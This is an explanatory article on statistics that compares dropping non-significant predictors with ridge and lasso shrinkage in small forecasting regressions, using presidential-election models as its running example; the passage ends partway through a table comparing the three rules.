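# Dropping Non-Significant Predictors versus Lasso and Ridge Shrinkage in Small Forecasting Regressions

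## What overfitting does to a small forecasting regression

Regression forecasts an outcome from a weighted sum of other measured quantities, called predictors. The forecaster finds the weights that best fit past cases where the predictors and the outcome are both known, then applies those weights to the next case. With thousands of past cases, this works about as well as one would hope. With a few dozen, the best-fitting weights also fit chance variation in those particular cases, so the forecasts are less accurate than the close fit to the past would suggest, a problem called overfitting. Anyone who forecasts from a small sample has to choose between two common remedies, deleting the weak predictors or shrinking the weights.

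### Twenty elections and five predictors

American presidential elections are a good running example because they are easy to count. *The problem with predicting presidential elections*, a Christian Science Monitor article, gives 17 usable elections for many models, because the economic data they need start only in 1948. Adding 2016, 2020 and 2024 brings the total to 20. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote from five predictors: economic growth, inflation, the president's approval rating, whether the sitting president is running, and whether the party has held the White House for more than one term.

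Published models usually use fewer predictors than that. For 2024, the political scientist Alan Abramowitz fitted three predictors to 18 elections (*Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election*, Rasmussen Reports), and Tien and Lewis-Beck used only two (*The political economy model presidential forecast for 2024*). The problem also arises outside the United States. Japan had held 28 lower-house elections under its postwar system by mid-2024, and *Forecasting Japanese elections* (2026) treats overfitting as the main hazard for any model of them with many parameters.

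The linear regression for the running case is

vote share = β₀ + β₁·growth + β₂·inflation + β₃·approval + β₄·president running + β₅·long tenure + ε

Here β₀ is the intercept, β₁ to β₅ are the coefficients, and ε is noise, the effect on that election of anything not in the predictors, such as a scandal or a poor candidate. The noise variance, σ², is the average squared size of ε. The true coefficients are unknown, so the forecaster estimates them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between fitted and actual vote shares. The number of coefficients the forecaster estimates, including the intercept, is k (six here), and the number of cases is n (20).

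For a yes/no outcome, such as whether the incumbent party wins, the usual tool is logistic regression. It puts the same kind of weighted sum through a curve that keeps the forecast between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−weighted sum))

The fitting procedure then looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

Each kind of forecast has its own score, and lower is better for both. Mean squared forecast error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome on new cases. Deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logs of the probabilities the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 90% adds 0.21 to the deviance if the event occurs and 4.61 if it does not, so deviance penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a linear model with normally distributed noise of known variance σ², deviance equals the total squared error divided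 by σ², plus a constant, so the two scores rank models identically.

### What a p-value measures

Estimates from 20 elections would have been different if the random noise in the data had been different. The standard error of a coefficient is the typical size of that variation, and the t-statistic is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least that far from zero if the true coefficient is zero and the model's other assumptions hold. By convention, a coefficient is "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, which with 20 elections and six estimates requires a t-statistic above about 2.14 or below about -2.14.

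The t-statistic mixes the size of an effect with how well the data can measure it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 26* (2015), a set of course notes on choosing predictors, explains that the statistic grows with the coefficient, the number of cases and the spread of the predictor, and falls with the noise and the predictor's correlation with the other predictors. A t-statistic of 1.4 for inflation is nowhere near significant with 20 elections. With four times as many elections and the same estimate and noise, it would double to 2.8 and the p-value would drop below 0.01, even though inflation would matter to voters no more than before.

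A large p-value does not show that a coefficient is zero or that the predictor is useless for forecasting, and a small one does not show that the effect is large. But the *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values, properly applied, as important tools. They show whether the data can distinguish a coefficient from zero. The Carnegie Mellon notes conclude that this is little help in finding the predictors that improve forecasts. That is perhaps a bit strong, since the t-statistic carries some information about which predictors do, but the 0.05 threshold was not chosen with forecast error in mind.

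### The arithmetic

Suppose the linear model is correct and the noise has the same variance in every election. Now imagine rerunning the 20 elections with the same predictor values and true coefficients but fresh noise. The model fitted to the first run will, on average, forecast the second run worse than it fits the first, and we can calculate by how much.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 21* (2015) compares the two squared errors term by term. For any one election, the expected squared gap between outcome and fitted value has four parts: the variance of the outcome, plus the variance of the fitted value, plus the square of any systematic miss, minus twice the covariance between outcome and fitted value. The first three are the same in both runs. The covariance is zero in the second run, because the fresh noise played no part in the fit, but positive in the first. If the incumbent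 party had done a point worse in 1980 through bad luck alone, least squares would have lowered the fitted value for 1980 too. Over the whole sample these covariances add up to kσ². On average, each point of luck in an election's outcome therefore moves its own fitted value by k/n of a point, which here is 0.3.

The gap between new and old error is thus 2σ²k/n. The error on the sample averages σ²(1 − k/n), and adding the gap gives:

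- error on the sample: σ²(1 − k/n)
- error on new cases: σ²(1 + k/n)

With 20 elections and six estimated coefficients, the expected mean squared error is 0.7σ² on the elections used to fit the model and 1.3σ² on new ones. The true coefficients would give σ² on both.

Suppose σ is three points of vote share. The typical miss is then about 2.5 points on the past elections and 3.4 on new ones. Three points is a plausible guess. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) argued in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?* that realistic 95% intervals for the national vote should span about seven points either side, which corresponds to a typical miss of around 3.5.

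The 1.3 is an optimistic approximation because it assumes that new elections have exactly the same predictor values as the old ones. In practice, growth rates and approval ratings vary between elections. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves that for least squares this variation can only raise the expected error. When the linear model is right and the predictors are normally distributed, the paper's formula simplifies to σ²(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), or about 1.46σ² for the running case, counting the intercept as a sixth such predictor. In the paper's simulations, predictors with long tails added quite a bit more variance than the formula implies, and economic growth is surely a long-tailed predictor in a sample that contains 2020.

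The table gives the error in multiples of σ² for 20 elections. Each row assumes the model is correct and leaves out no relevant predictors.

| Model | k | Past elections | New, same predictor values | New, fresh predictor values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors | 3 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Three predictors | 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Five predictors | 6 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Five predictors, separate coefficients before and after 1984 | 12 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.71 |

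Campbell (2014), in *Issues in Presidential Election Forecasting*, pointed out that the two-party vote had a standard deviation of 6.8 points from 1948 to 1984 and only 3.1 points afterwards, so coefficients from the earlier period are probably too large for the later one. The standard remedy is to let the coefficients differ between the periods, but Campbell judged that infeasible with so few elections. The last row of the table shows why, since the fit to the past improves to 0.40σ² while the error on a new election nearly doubles.

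### Bias and variance

The table also seems to say that fewer predictors are always better, which is wrong, because a real forecaster may leave out something that matters. The general formula has three parts:

expected error on new cases = σ² + bias² + variance

Variance is how much the forecasts scatter across runs of history because different noise in each run changes the estimated coefficients. Bias is the difference between the average forecast over all those runs and the true expected outcome. If the five-predictor model is correct, it has no bias, and its variance is kσ²/n, or 0.3σ².

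Deleting inflation leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate, which reduces the variance by σ²/20, or 0.05σ², but the forecasts then miss whatever inflation contributed beyond the other four predictors. If that contribution has an average square of 0.02σ², the error falls from 1.30σ² to 1.27σ², so the model without inflation forecasts better even though the correct model includes it. If the contribution is 0.20σ², the error rises to 1.45σ². These figures apply only when the forecaster decides to delete inflation before looking at the data. If the forecaster uses the same 20 elections to decide, their noise affects which predictors are kept.

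### How overfitting shows

The most direct sign of overfitting is a gap between a model's error on the sample and its error on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in building the model. The simplest way to measure this gap is to leave out one election, fit the model to the other 19, forecast the missing one, and repeat this for each election. With least squares, the error on the left-out case can be calculated without refitting. It equals the case's ordinary residual (actual minus fitted value) divided by one minus its leverage, which is the drag described above, the share of its own luck that a case passes on to its fitted value. At the average leverage of 0.3, a residual of 2 points becomes a held-out error of 2.9 points. For an unusual election with a leverage of 0.6, it becomes 5 points.

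A similar gap between fit and forecast accuracy came up in a 2012 dispute over models that predict presidential elections from "fundamentals", mostly the economy. Nate Silver, in *Models Based on ‘Fundamentals’ Have Failed at Predicting Presidential Elections*, called their record since 1992 very poor. According to the summary in Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters*, all the models had fitted their own samples excellently. *Fun With Forecast Models* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012) countered that the three strongest models did quite well. There were too few elections for either side to prove much. Still, as Campbell warns, a model that is essentially noise can look good on measures of fit by luck.

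Overfitting also shows up in the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from regressing the outcomes of new cases on the model's forecasts. For logistic regression, the weighted sum of the predictors is used in place of the predicted probability. The ideal slope is 1, but overfitting pushes it lower because errors in the estimated coefficients spread out the forecasts without spreading out the outcomes. Only new cases are informative, since the slope is 1 by construction on the sample used to fit the model.

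Much of the evidence on overfitting comes from medicine, where doctors use regression models to estimate a patient's risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, describe the typical symptom as probabilities too close to 0 for low-risk patients and too close to 1 for high-risk ones. This gives a calibration slope below 1. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, patients whose predicted risk is 90% have a real risk of about 82%. van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, simulated 4,032 kinds of medical data set. The slopes from ordinary logistic regression were below 1 on average and moved closer to 1 as the data sets grew.

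The third sign of overfitting is a coefficient that changes a lot when one case is dropped. In the running example, we can check the growth coefficient by refitting the model 20 times, leaving out a different election each time. If the coefficient halves without 1964, much of it depended on that election. Abramowitz's 2024 model leaves out 2020, and in a sample this small, it is worth checking how far even one exclusion moves the coefficients. Large changes are weaker evidence than the other two signs, though, because growth and approval tend to rise together, so weight can shift from one to the other while the forecasts barely change.

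### Many rows, few events

A logistic regression can have thousands of rows and still be small if few of them record the event being forecast. Suppose a model of civil war onset uses 1,000 country-years, 20 of which saw a war begin. The estimated effect of a predictor depends roughly on the difference between its average in the 20 war years and its average in the other 980. The variance of that difference is proportional to 1/20 + 1/980, or 0.051. Adding another 980 peaceful years would lower this only to 0.0505, because the first average would still rest on 20 cases. A sample of 80 rows, half of them wars, would do just as well, at 1/40 + 1/40 = 0.05. With so few events, some combination of predictors may also split the outcomes perfectly, a problem called separation, which makes the ordinary estimates infinite.

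Medical statisticians therefore count events per variable, the number of cases in the rarer class divided by the number of candidate predictors. With 20 wars and five predictors, the value is 4. The traditional minimum is 10, but there is little evidence for it. van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, noted that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported it. In the larger set of medical simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, events per variable alone explained less than half of the variation in how far the forecast probabilities fell from the true ones. The total number of cases, the share of events and the number of predictors together explained more than 93%. The war example shows why, since the 80 balanced rows contain twice as many events as the 1,000 unbalanced ones but are no more informative. Events per variable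 is useful as a quick warning but is a poor basis for planning a study.

A dataset can also have fewer effective observations than rows when its rows are correlated. Twenty presidential elections provide about 1,000 state results, but Grimmer, Knox and Westwood's work on judging the reliability of election forecasts showed that states contribute few effective observations, partly because their results are correlated. In 2016, for example, the national result was a surprise in most states at once.

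With few cases, a forecaster has reason to accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more. One way to do this is to drop the predictors that are not statistically significant and refit the regression on the rest. The other is to start with all the predictors and shrink their coefficients towards zero with a ridge or lasso penalty. The strength of the penalty is chosen by cross-validation, which scores each candidate strength on data left out of the fit.

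## Dropping predictors that are not statistically significant

Statistical software prints a p-value beside every coefficient, which makes dropping predictors easier than shrinking their coefficients. The usual cut-off is 0.05, but forecasters apply it in several ways, which can produce quite different models from the same data.

In one-pass deletion, the forecaster fits a model with all the predictors, removes every one that fails the significance test, and refits once. In backward elimination, the forecaster removes only the least significant predictor, refits, and repeats until every remaining predictor passes. Refitting after each removal matters because removing one predictor changes the coefficients and standard errors of any others correlated with it. Some forecasters skip the full model, regress the outcome on each predictor separately, and keep the significant ones.

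In *Variable selection*, a review for medical statisticians, Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018) advise against screening predictors one at a time, though they call it one of the most popular approaches in many fields. A predictor's effect on its own can differ a lot from its effect alongside others. Suppose one predictor raises the outcome by a point per unit, another lowers it by a point per unit, both have the same spread, and their correlation is 0.9. In a regression on the first predictor alone, the outcome rises by only 0.1 points per unit, because the second predictor usually rises too and cancels most of the effect. Screening would probably remove both, even though the two together might forecast well. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that biostatisticians widely prefer backward elimination among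 the stepwise methods because it starts from a plausible model.

### When deleting a predictor lowers the error

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, worked out when deleting a predictor improves the forecast in a simple case, a linear model with an intercept and two predictors. The forecaster knows both predictors' values for the new observation and decides only whether to delete the second predictor.

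The answer depends on that predictor's noncentrality, ψ, which is its true coefficient divided by the standard error of the estimate. This is roughly the t-statistic the predictor would show on average over many reruns of history. For a predictor with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with the other predictor,

ψ² = nβ₂²(1 − ρ²)/σ²

The full model has three coefficients to estimate, so by the arithmetic of the last section its error on a new case is

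σ²(1 + 3/n)

Deleting the second predictor leaves only two coefficients to estimate. But whatever that predictor contributed beyond the other one now counts as noise, which raises the noise variance from σ² to σ²(1 + ψ²/n). The reduced model's error is therefore

σ²(1 + ψ²/n)(1 + 2/n)

Subtracting the full model's error from the reduced model's gives

(σ²/n) × [ψ²(1 + 2/n) − 1]

Deletion lowers the error only if this is negative, which requires ψ² to be below n/(n + 2). The threshold is 0.96 with 50 cases and 0.996 with 500, so it is effectively 1. Keeping the predictor adds about σ²/n to the error because its coefficient must be estimated, and deleting it adds about ψ²σ²/n because its information is lost. The correlation between the predictors matters only through ψ.

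The inflation example in the last section fits this rule. With 20 elections, a contribution of 0.02σ² gives a ψ² of 0.4, and dropping the predictor helped. A contribution of 0.20σ² gives a ψ² of 4, and dropping it hurt.

The threshold is somewhat higher in a sample that small, because the 3/n and 2/n terms leave out the extra error from fresh predictor values. Under the last section's formula for fresh, normally distributed predictors, a fifth predictor is worth keeping in a 20-election model only when its ψ² is above about 1.5.

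### Why 1.96 is the wrong cut-off

The 1.96 cut-off, the large-sample counterpart of the 2.14 in the last section, suits someone who wants to avoid reporting effects that do not exist. A forecaster instead needs to know whether the coefficient is large enough that estimating it adds less forecast error than dropping the predictor would. A noncentrality of a little over 1 is enough for that.

We can't observe ψ, but t² − 1 is a rough estimate of ψ², because sampling noise adds about 1 to t² on average. At a t-statistic of 1.96 the estimate is 2.8, nearly three times the break-even value. The inflation coefficient in the last section had a t-statistic of 1.4, which gives an estimate of 0.96, just below break-even. With only 20 elections, keeping inflation probably makes the forecasts slightly worse, but the choice is close, and a p-value of 0.18 makes the case for dropping it look much stronger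 than it is.

Castle and colleagues also calculated the average error of a forecaster who tests the predictor and then acts on the result. If p is the probability that the predictor passes, then

error after testing = p × (full model's error) + (1 − p) × (reduced model's error)

The table shows their results for 50 cases as the rule's error divided by the error from always keeping the predictor. A ratio below 1 means the rule forecasts better.

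| Rule | ψ² = 0 | ψ² = 1 | ψ² = 4 | ψ² = 9 | ψ² = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0.981 | 1.001 | 1.060 | 1.158 | 1.295 |
| Delete if it fails a 5% test | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.006 |
| Delete if it fails a 16% test | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.016 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Testing does the most harm in the middle of the table. At ψ² = 4, dropping the predictor adds about 6% to the error, but the predictor passes a 5% test only 51% of the time. The forecaster therefore drops it about half the time, which adds nearly 3% to the error on average. Dropping a predictor with ψ² = 16 would add even more error, but such a predictor passes the test 98% of the time.

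In the table, the 16% test gains almost as much as the 5% test when the predictor is useless and roughly halves the loss for predictors of intermediate strength. But the first column overstates the gain from both tests, because the formula treats passing the test as unrelated to the size of the estimate. A useless predictor passes only in samples where noise has given it a large coefficient, which is when including it does most damage. Allowing for this, and assuming normally distributed estimates, the gain from testing a useless predictor falls from 1.8% to about 1.4% with the 5% test and from 1.6% to about 0.8% with the 16% test. The noncentrality at which testing stops helping also falls, from 1 to about 0.8. At ψ² = 4 the loss is still 2.7% for the 5% test, and about 1.2% for the 16% test.

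These differences are small, but they are for one predictor and 50 cases. With 20 elections and six coefficients, each decision has about twice the effect, and there are five decisions to make.

### The 16% test and the Akaike criterion

The 16% figure comes from the break-even point, ψ² = 1. At that point t² averages about 2, so Castle and colleagues set the cut-off at t² = 2, or a t-statistic of about 1.41. If the true coefficient is zero, t² exceeds 2 about 16% of the time.

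The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, leads to the same cut-off. It is a score for comparing models fitted to the same data, and lower is better:

AIC = deviance + 2 × (number of estimated parameters)

Adding a predictor always lowers the deviance on the sample, even if the predictor is pure noise. The AIC's second term corrects for this, so that the AIC approximates (up to a constant) the deviance the model would have on new data. An extra predictor improves the AIC only if it lowers the deviance by more than 2. In a large sample the drop in deviance is about t², so choosing the model with the lower AIC means keeping the predictor when t² is above 2. Heinze and colleagues give the corresponding significance level as 0.157.

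Many forecasters use this rule without thinking of it as a significance test. R's built-in function for stepwise selection uses the AIC by default. In Carnegie Mellon's course notes, the function cuts a model of house prices from ten predictors to six by removing bathrooms, air conditioning, the pool and being next to a highway.

The match with 16% holds only in large samples. In small ones, the AIC tends to favor models with too many predictors, and statisticians use a corrected version, AICc, which adds

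2m(m + 1)/(n − m − 1)

where m is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance. Take the choice between four and five predictors with 20 elections. The ordinary AIC favors the fifth predictor if its t-statistic is above about 1.2, a p-value of about 0.25. With the AICc the t-statistic has to be above about 1.97, a p-value of about 0.07. So for the election forecaster, the corrected criterion is nearly as strict as the 5% test, where the cut-off is 2.14. The argument for a looser test applies mostly to samples of a hundred or so, not to samples of 20.

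The best significance level also depends on how many candidate predictors there are and how strong they are. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in slides for a Bank of England conference, reported simulations with 15 candidates, their lagged values and 100 observations. They concluded that a level of about 10% suited that case, compared with 16% for two predictors. When five predictors had a noncentrality of 4 and the rest were useless, the 5% test had an error of 1.24, compared with 1.33 for the 16% test (the noise variance was 1). Very strict or very loose levels, such as 0.1% and 50%, could make the forecasts substantially worse.

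Heinze and colleagues give similar advice for medical models. They recommend the AIC, and no stricter significance level, when there are fewer than 25 events per variable. With more data, researchers who believe that a simple true model exists may prefer a 5% level. They warn that no single level suits every problem.

### What testing does to the surviving coefficients

The test also distorts the coefficients of the predictors it keeps. Suppose each extra point of inflation truly lowers the incumbent party's vote share by 0.5 points and the standard error is also 0.5, so the noncentrality is 1. To pass a 5% test, an estimate has to be at least 0.98 in size, almost double the true effect. The estimates that pass average about 1.25 in size, two and a half times the true effect.

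van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that this happens in general. The relative exaggeration grows as power falls, where power is the probability that a real effect passes the test. At a noncentrality of 2 the average surviving estimate is about 1.4 times the truth, and at 4 the exaggeration is only about 1%. A looser test helps a little, since with a 16% test the factor at a noncentrality of 1 is about 2.1.

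A model built by deletion therefore tends to give too much weight to its weaker predictors. Its forecast will be too pessimistic about the incumbent in a year of high inflation and too optimistic in a year of low inflation. On new data, this pushes the calibration slope below 1. Medical statisticians sometimes correct for it by multiplying the remaining coefficients by shrinkage factors, but freerangestats.info (2024), in a list of the faults of stepwise selection, notes that people rarely do this.

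The same list includes understated forecast uncertainty. Standard formulas for standard errors and intervals assume that the forecaster chose the predictors before seeing the data. When the forecaster drops predictors based on their p-values, the standard errors are too small and the intervals too narrow. The remaining p-values are also too small, and backward elimination removes predictors until only significant ones remain, so a final model in which every predictor is significant is weak evidence that the model is good.

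### Correlated predictors

When two predictors carry much of the same information, the data may show clearly that the pair matters without showing which one is responsible. Suppose growth and approval have equal effects, and each would have a noncentrality of 3 if uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are 2.3 times as large and each noncentrality falls to 1.3, so each predictor will usually fail a 5% test.

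One-pass deletion removes both growth and approval and loses nearly everything they contributed, which in this example adds about 1.7σ² to the error with 20 elections. Backward elimination first removes one, say approval, and refits the model. Growth then picks up most of approval's effect, its noncentrality rises to about 5.5, and it stays in the model. Losing approval alone adds less than 0.1σ² to the error, and not having to estimate its coefficient reduces the error by about the same amount.

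Rob Hyndman, a statistician who wrote a widely used forecasting textbook, argues against selecting predictors by p-value, partly because predictors can be correlated. In the textbook's section *Selecting predictors*, he calls it "invalid" to fit all the predictors and disregard those with p-values above 0.05. He recommends comparing models on a measure of predictive accuracy instead, such as the AIC, the AICc or the error from leaving out one case at a time. Five predictors give only 32 possible models, so a forecaster can score them all. When there are too many models to score, he suggests backward elimination using one of those measures rather than p-values.

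The textbook's example is a model of US consumption with four predictors (income, production, savings and unemployment). Production and unemployment are strongly correlated. The AIC scores imply t-statistics of about 1.8 for production and 2 for unemployment, so production fails a 5% test and unemployment is borderline. Removing production alone leaves the leave-one-out error at 0.116, removing unemployment alone raises it to 0.118, and removing both raises it to 0.129, an increase of 11%. A forecaster who used a slightly stricter test and dropped all the non-significant predictors at once would have removed both, losing useful information that neither p-value showed.

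In the R-bloggers post *Statistical tests for variable selection*, Hyndman also argues that a significant predictor can be better left out, for example when it has high variability and a small coefficient in a large sample. This is harder to accept, because a predictor with high variability contributes more to the forecasts as well as having a larger t-statistic, and ψ² compares that contribution with the error added by estimating the coefficient. If a predictor is significant because its noncentrality is above 1, keeping it lowers the expected error, although perhaps by a trivial amount. Leaving it out is better only if the t-statistic was large by chance or the relationship later changes.

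Correlation also makes a predictor's significance depend on which others are in the model. Heinze and colleagues give a medical example of predicting body fat percentage. In a model with weight and height, the t-statistic for height is about −9.5. After adding abdomen circumference, it is about −1.5, and a 5% test would remove height. Removing it is reasonable for forecasting, since abdomen circumference already supplies most of the information and the fit is almost the same without height. However, the test result does not show that height is unrelated to body fat.

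### A different model from each sample

The list of surviving predictors is itself an estimate, and a noisy one in small samples. Suppose that all five predictors in the election model matter, are uncorrelated, and have a noncentrality of 2 each. Each then passes a 5% test about half the time, so the probability that all five pass is under 4%, and the 32 possible models are about equally likely. If the forecaster could rerun the 20 elections, the second run would very probably lead to a different model. Published accounts rarely show this instability because they report only the final list.

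A forecaster can check how stable the selection is by resampling. The forecaster draws 20 elections at random, with replacement, from the 20 available, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then repeats the whole backward elimination on the new sample and records which predictors are kept. These steps are repeated several hundred times. A predictor kept in 95% of the samples is a safer choice than one kept in 40%.

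The percentages can be misleading when predictors are correlated. Sauerbrei and colleagues point out that two predictors may substitute for each other, so that one or the other appears in every sample but each appears in only about half. A forecaster who judges them separately might delete both, repeating the mistake of one-pass deletion. Counting how often at least one of the pair is selected helps avoid this.

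Unstable selection does not necessarily make forecasts bad. If growth and approval are near-substitutes, a model with either one will forecast about equally well, as with production and unemployment in the consumption example. Instability matters more when the predictors carry different information, because the forecaster then drops a different useful predictor in each sample.

### The case for testing

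One reason forecasters still delete predictors by significance is that testing is easy. It requires only the standard regression printout, with no penalty to tune and no special software. Testing also avoids the large errors that deleting by guesswork can cause. As the earlier table shows, always deleting a predictor with a ψ² of 16 raises the error by almost 30%, while deleting it only if it fails a 5% test raises the error by less than 1%.

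A smaller model also needs fewer inputs. Someone has to collect every predictor for every new case, and a model that needs an expensive survey for a small gain in accuracy may go unused. Sauerbrei and colleagues make this point about medical models that include a hard-to-obtain measurement with only a small effect. Lasso can also remove predictors, but ridge keeps them all. If the main concern is saving on data collection, though, the forecaster can rank predictors by cost as well as by p-value, and delete the expensive ones first when the p-values are similar.

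Another argument for dropping predictors is that it can improve accuracy. Sauerbrei and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that a regression on a few variables is usually "more accurate and certainly simpler" than one on many. Under the noncentrality rule, this is true if most of the candidates have noncentralities below 1. Forecasters can't use the rule to find out whether their candidates meet that condition, and those who chose five predictors on good theoretical grounds have less reason to expect it than those who collected 30 because they were available.

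### When a predictor's mean shifts

A useless predictor does limited harm while it stays near its usual values, because its estimated coefficient is probably small. The harm grows when the predictor moves far from its past average, because the forecaster then multiplies the error in the coefficient by an unusually large number. A collapse in economic growth like the one in 2020 could cause this in an election model.

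Castle and colleagues examined a case where the second predictor's mean jumps by four standard deviations just before the new case. The relationship between the predictors and the outcome stays the same, and the forecaster knows the second predictor's new value. The table again shows the error with 50 past cases, relative to always keeping that predictor.

| Rule | ψ² = 0 | ψ² = 1 | ψ² = 4 | ψ² = 9 | ψ² = 16 |
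|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0.709 | 1.014 | 1.927 | 3.450 | 5.582 |
| Delete if it fails a 5% test | 0.724 | 1.011 | 1.449 | 1.366 | 1.095 |
| Delete if it fails a 16% test | 0.756 | 1.009 | 1.256 | 1.136 | 1.022 |

The break-even point is still at about ψ² = 1, but mistakes in either direction now cost far more. Testing a useless predictor at the 5% level lowers the error by 28%, compared with 2% when nothing shifts. Testing a useful one with a ψ² of 4 raises the error by 45%, compared with 3%. The looser test is the safer choice here, since it gives up about three points of the gain and avoids almost half of the loss. (The first column again overstates the gains somewhat, for the reason given earlier.)

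With many candidate predictors, the best significance level depends on which of them shift. The 2018 slides report a simulation with seven useless predictors and eight useful ones, whose noncentralities ranged from 0.5 to 4. The table shows mean squared forecast errors when the mean of some or all of the predictors jumps by four standard deviations. The noise variance is 1, and the forecaster knows the predictors' new values.

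| What shifts | Correct predictors | 5% test | 16% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| The useful predictors | 1.55 | 2.55 | 2.22 |
| The useless predictors | 1.13 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| All predictors | 1.54 | 2.73 | 2.50 |

The stricter test removes more predictors, so it does better than the looser test if only useless predictors shift and worse if useful ones do. A forecaster seldom knows in advance which will happen. Castle and colleagues suggest a level between 10% and 16% to guard against the extremes, and the last row supports this, since the looser test also does better when everything shifts at once.

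These results assume that the forecaster knows the predictor's value for the new case. A forecaster working well before an election may have to forecast growth as well as the vote. If the forecaster uses the past average of growth and growth then shifts without warning, the choice of rule makes no difference. Every ratio in the two-predictor case is 1.000 because the error from missing the shift is much larger than any error from keeping or deleting the predictor. If the shift happens in the most recent past case and the forecaster carries that value forward, the choice matters, but less than when the new value is known. At ψ² = 4, the 5% test raises the error by 13% and the 16% test by 7.5%.

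## Shrinking coefficients with ridge and lasso

A significance test either keeps a coefficient at its full estimated size or sets it to zero, while shrinkage also allows values in between. The forecaster starts with all the predictors and adds a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors that the regression minimizes. A coefficient then moves away from zero only as long as the improvement in fit outweighs the extra penalty.

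### The two penalties

For a linear regression on n cases, ridge chooses the coefficients that minimize

(1/2n) × (sum of squared gaps between outcome and fitted value) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared coefficients)

and lasso chooses the ones that minimize

(1/2n) × (sum of squared gaps between outcome and fitted value) + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

The penalty strength, λ, is zero or positive. When λ is zero, both methods give ordinary least squares. When λ is very large, every coefficient is zero or close to zero, and the forecast is the average past outcome.

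Logistic regression takes the same penalties, with the deviance in place of the squared gaps:

- ridge: (1/2n) × deviance + (λ/2) × (sum of squared coefficients)
- lasso: (1/2n) × deviance + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

This is the scaling in glmnet, the R package that many forecasters use for both methods. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) instead adds the penalty to the sum of squares without dividing by n. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) replaces the penalty with an upper limit on the sum of absolute coefficients, which leads to the same solutions. A λ from one paper or program therefore has to be converted before it is used in another that scales the terms differently.

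### The procedure

The forecaster begins by standardizing the predictors, which means subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. If growth has a coefficient of 0.6 when measured in percentage points, it has a coefficient of 60 when measured as a fraction. The two models make identical forecasts, but ridge's penalty on the second coefficient is 10,000 times as large. After standardizing, each coefficient is the change in vote share for a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor. By default, glmnet standardizes the predictors and converts the coefficients back to the original units.

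The penalty leaves out the intercept, because otherwise a strong penalty would pull every forecast towards a vote share of zero instead of towards the average. The University of Helsinki's *HDS6 penalized regression* notes explain that in a linear model, the forecaster can center the outcome and predictors and then drop the intercept. A logistic model keeps the intercept but does not penalize it. A forecaster can also exempt a predictor from the penalty, as medical researchers sometimes do with age and sex.

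The next step is to choose a grid of λ values. By default, glmnet uses 100, evenly spaced on a log scale. For lasso, the grid starts at the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero and, when there are more cases than predictors, runs down to a ten-thousandth of that value. No λ sets every ridge coefficient to zero, so glmnet starts and ends the ridge grid 1,000 times higher. If the outcome is standardized and its largest correlation with any predictor is 0.6, the smallest ridge λ is 0.06, which still shrinks every coefficient by about 6% when the predictors are uncorrelated. If the best score falls at the end of the grid, the forecaster should extend it.

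Cross-validation then scores each λ. With 20 elections, the forecaster might split them at random into ten pairs. For each pair, the forecaster standardizes the predictors using only the other 18 elections, fits the model to those 18 at all 100 values of λ, and forecasts the two that were left out. After ten rounds, every election has a held-out forecast at every λ, and the forecaster averages the deviance (or squared error, for a linear model) across the 20. *Adding bias to reduce variance in psychological results* (Helwig, 2017) shows that the leverage formula for leaving out one case at a time still works for ridge, so each λ needs only one fit.

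Finally, the forecaster picks a λ, usually the one with the lowest average error, refits the model at that λ on all 20 elections, and discards the coefficients from the ten partial fits. The average error for the chosen λ slightly understates the forecast error, because the forecaster used the same errors to choose λ. Avoiding this bias requires nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training part.

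In a glmnet documentation example with a yes/no outcome, the cross-validated deviance per case is 1.41 with no predictors, about the same as giving every case a probability of 50%. As the penalty λ weakens, the deviance drops to 0.81, so the model forecasts well with a moderate penalty. The deviance then climbs to 2.84 at the weakest penalty, far worse than always forecasting 50%, because the nearly unpenalized model makes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

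### What each method does to one estimate

When the predictors are standardized and uncorrelated, each coefficient can be worked out separately. Let z be the least-squares estimate. Then

- ridge gives z/(1 + λ)
- lasso moves z towards zero by λ, and stops at zero if it gets there
- a significance test gives z if it is far enough from zero, and 0 if not

With 20 elections and the 3-point noise assumed earlier, the standard error of a standardized coefficient is 3/√20, or 0.67. An estimate must therefore be at least 2.14 × 0.67 = 1.44 to be significant at the 5% level. The table applies all three rules to the same five estimates, with λ = 0.5 for both penalties.

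| Least-squares estimate | Ridge | Lasso | 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
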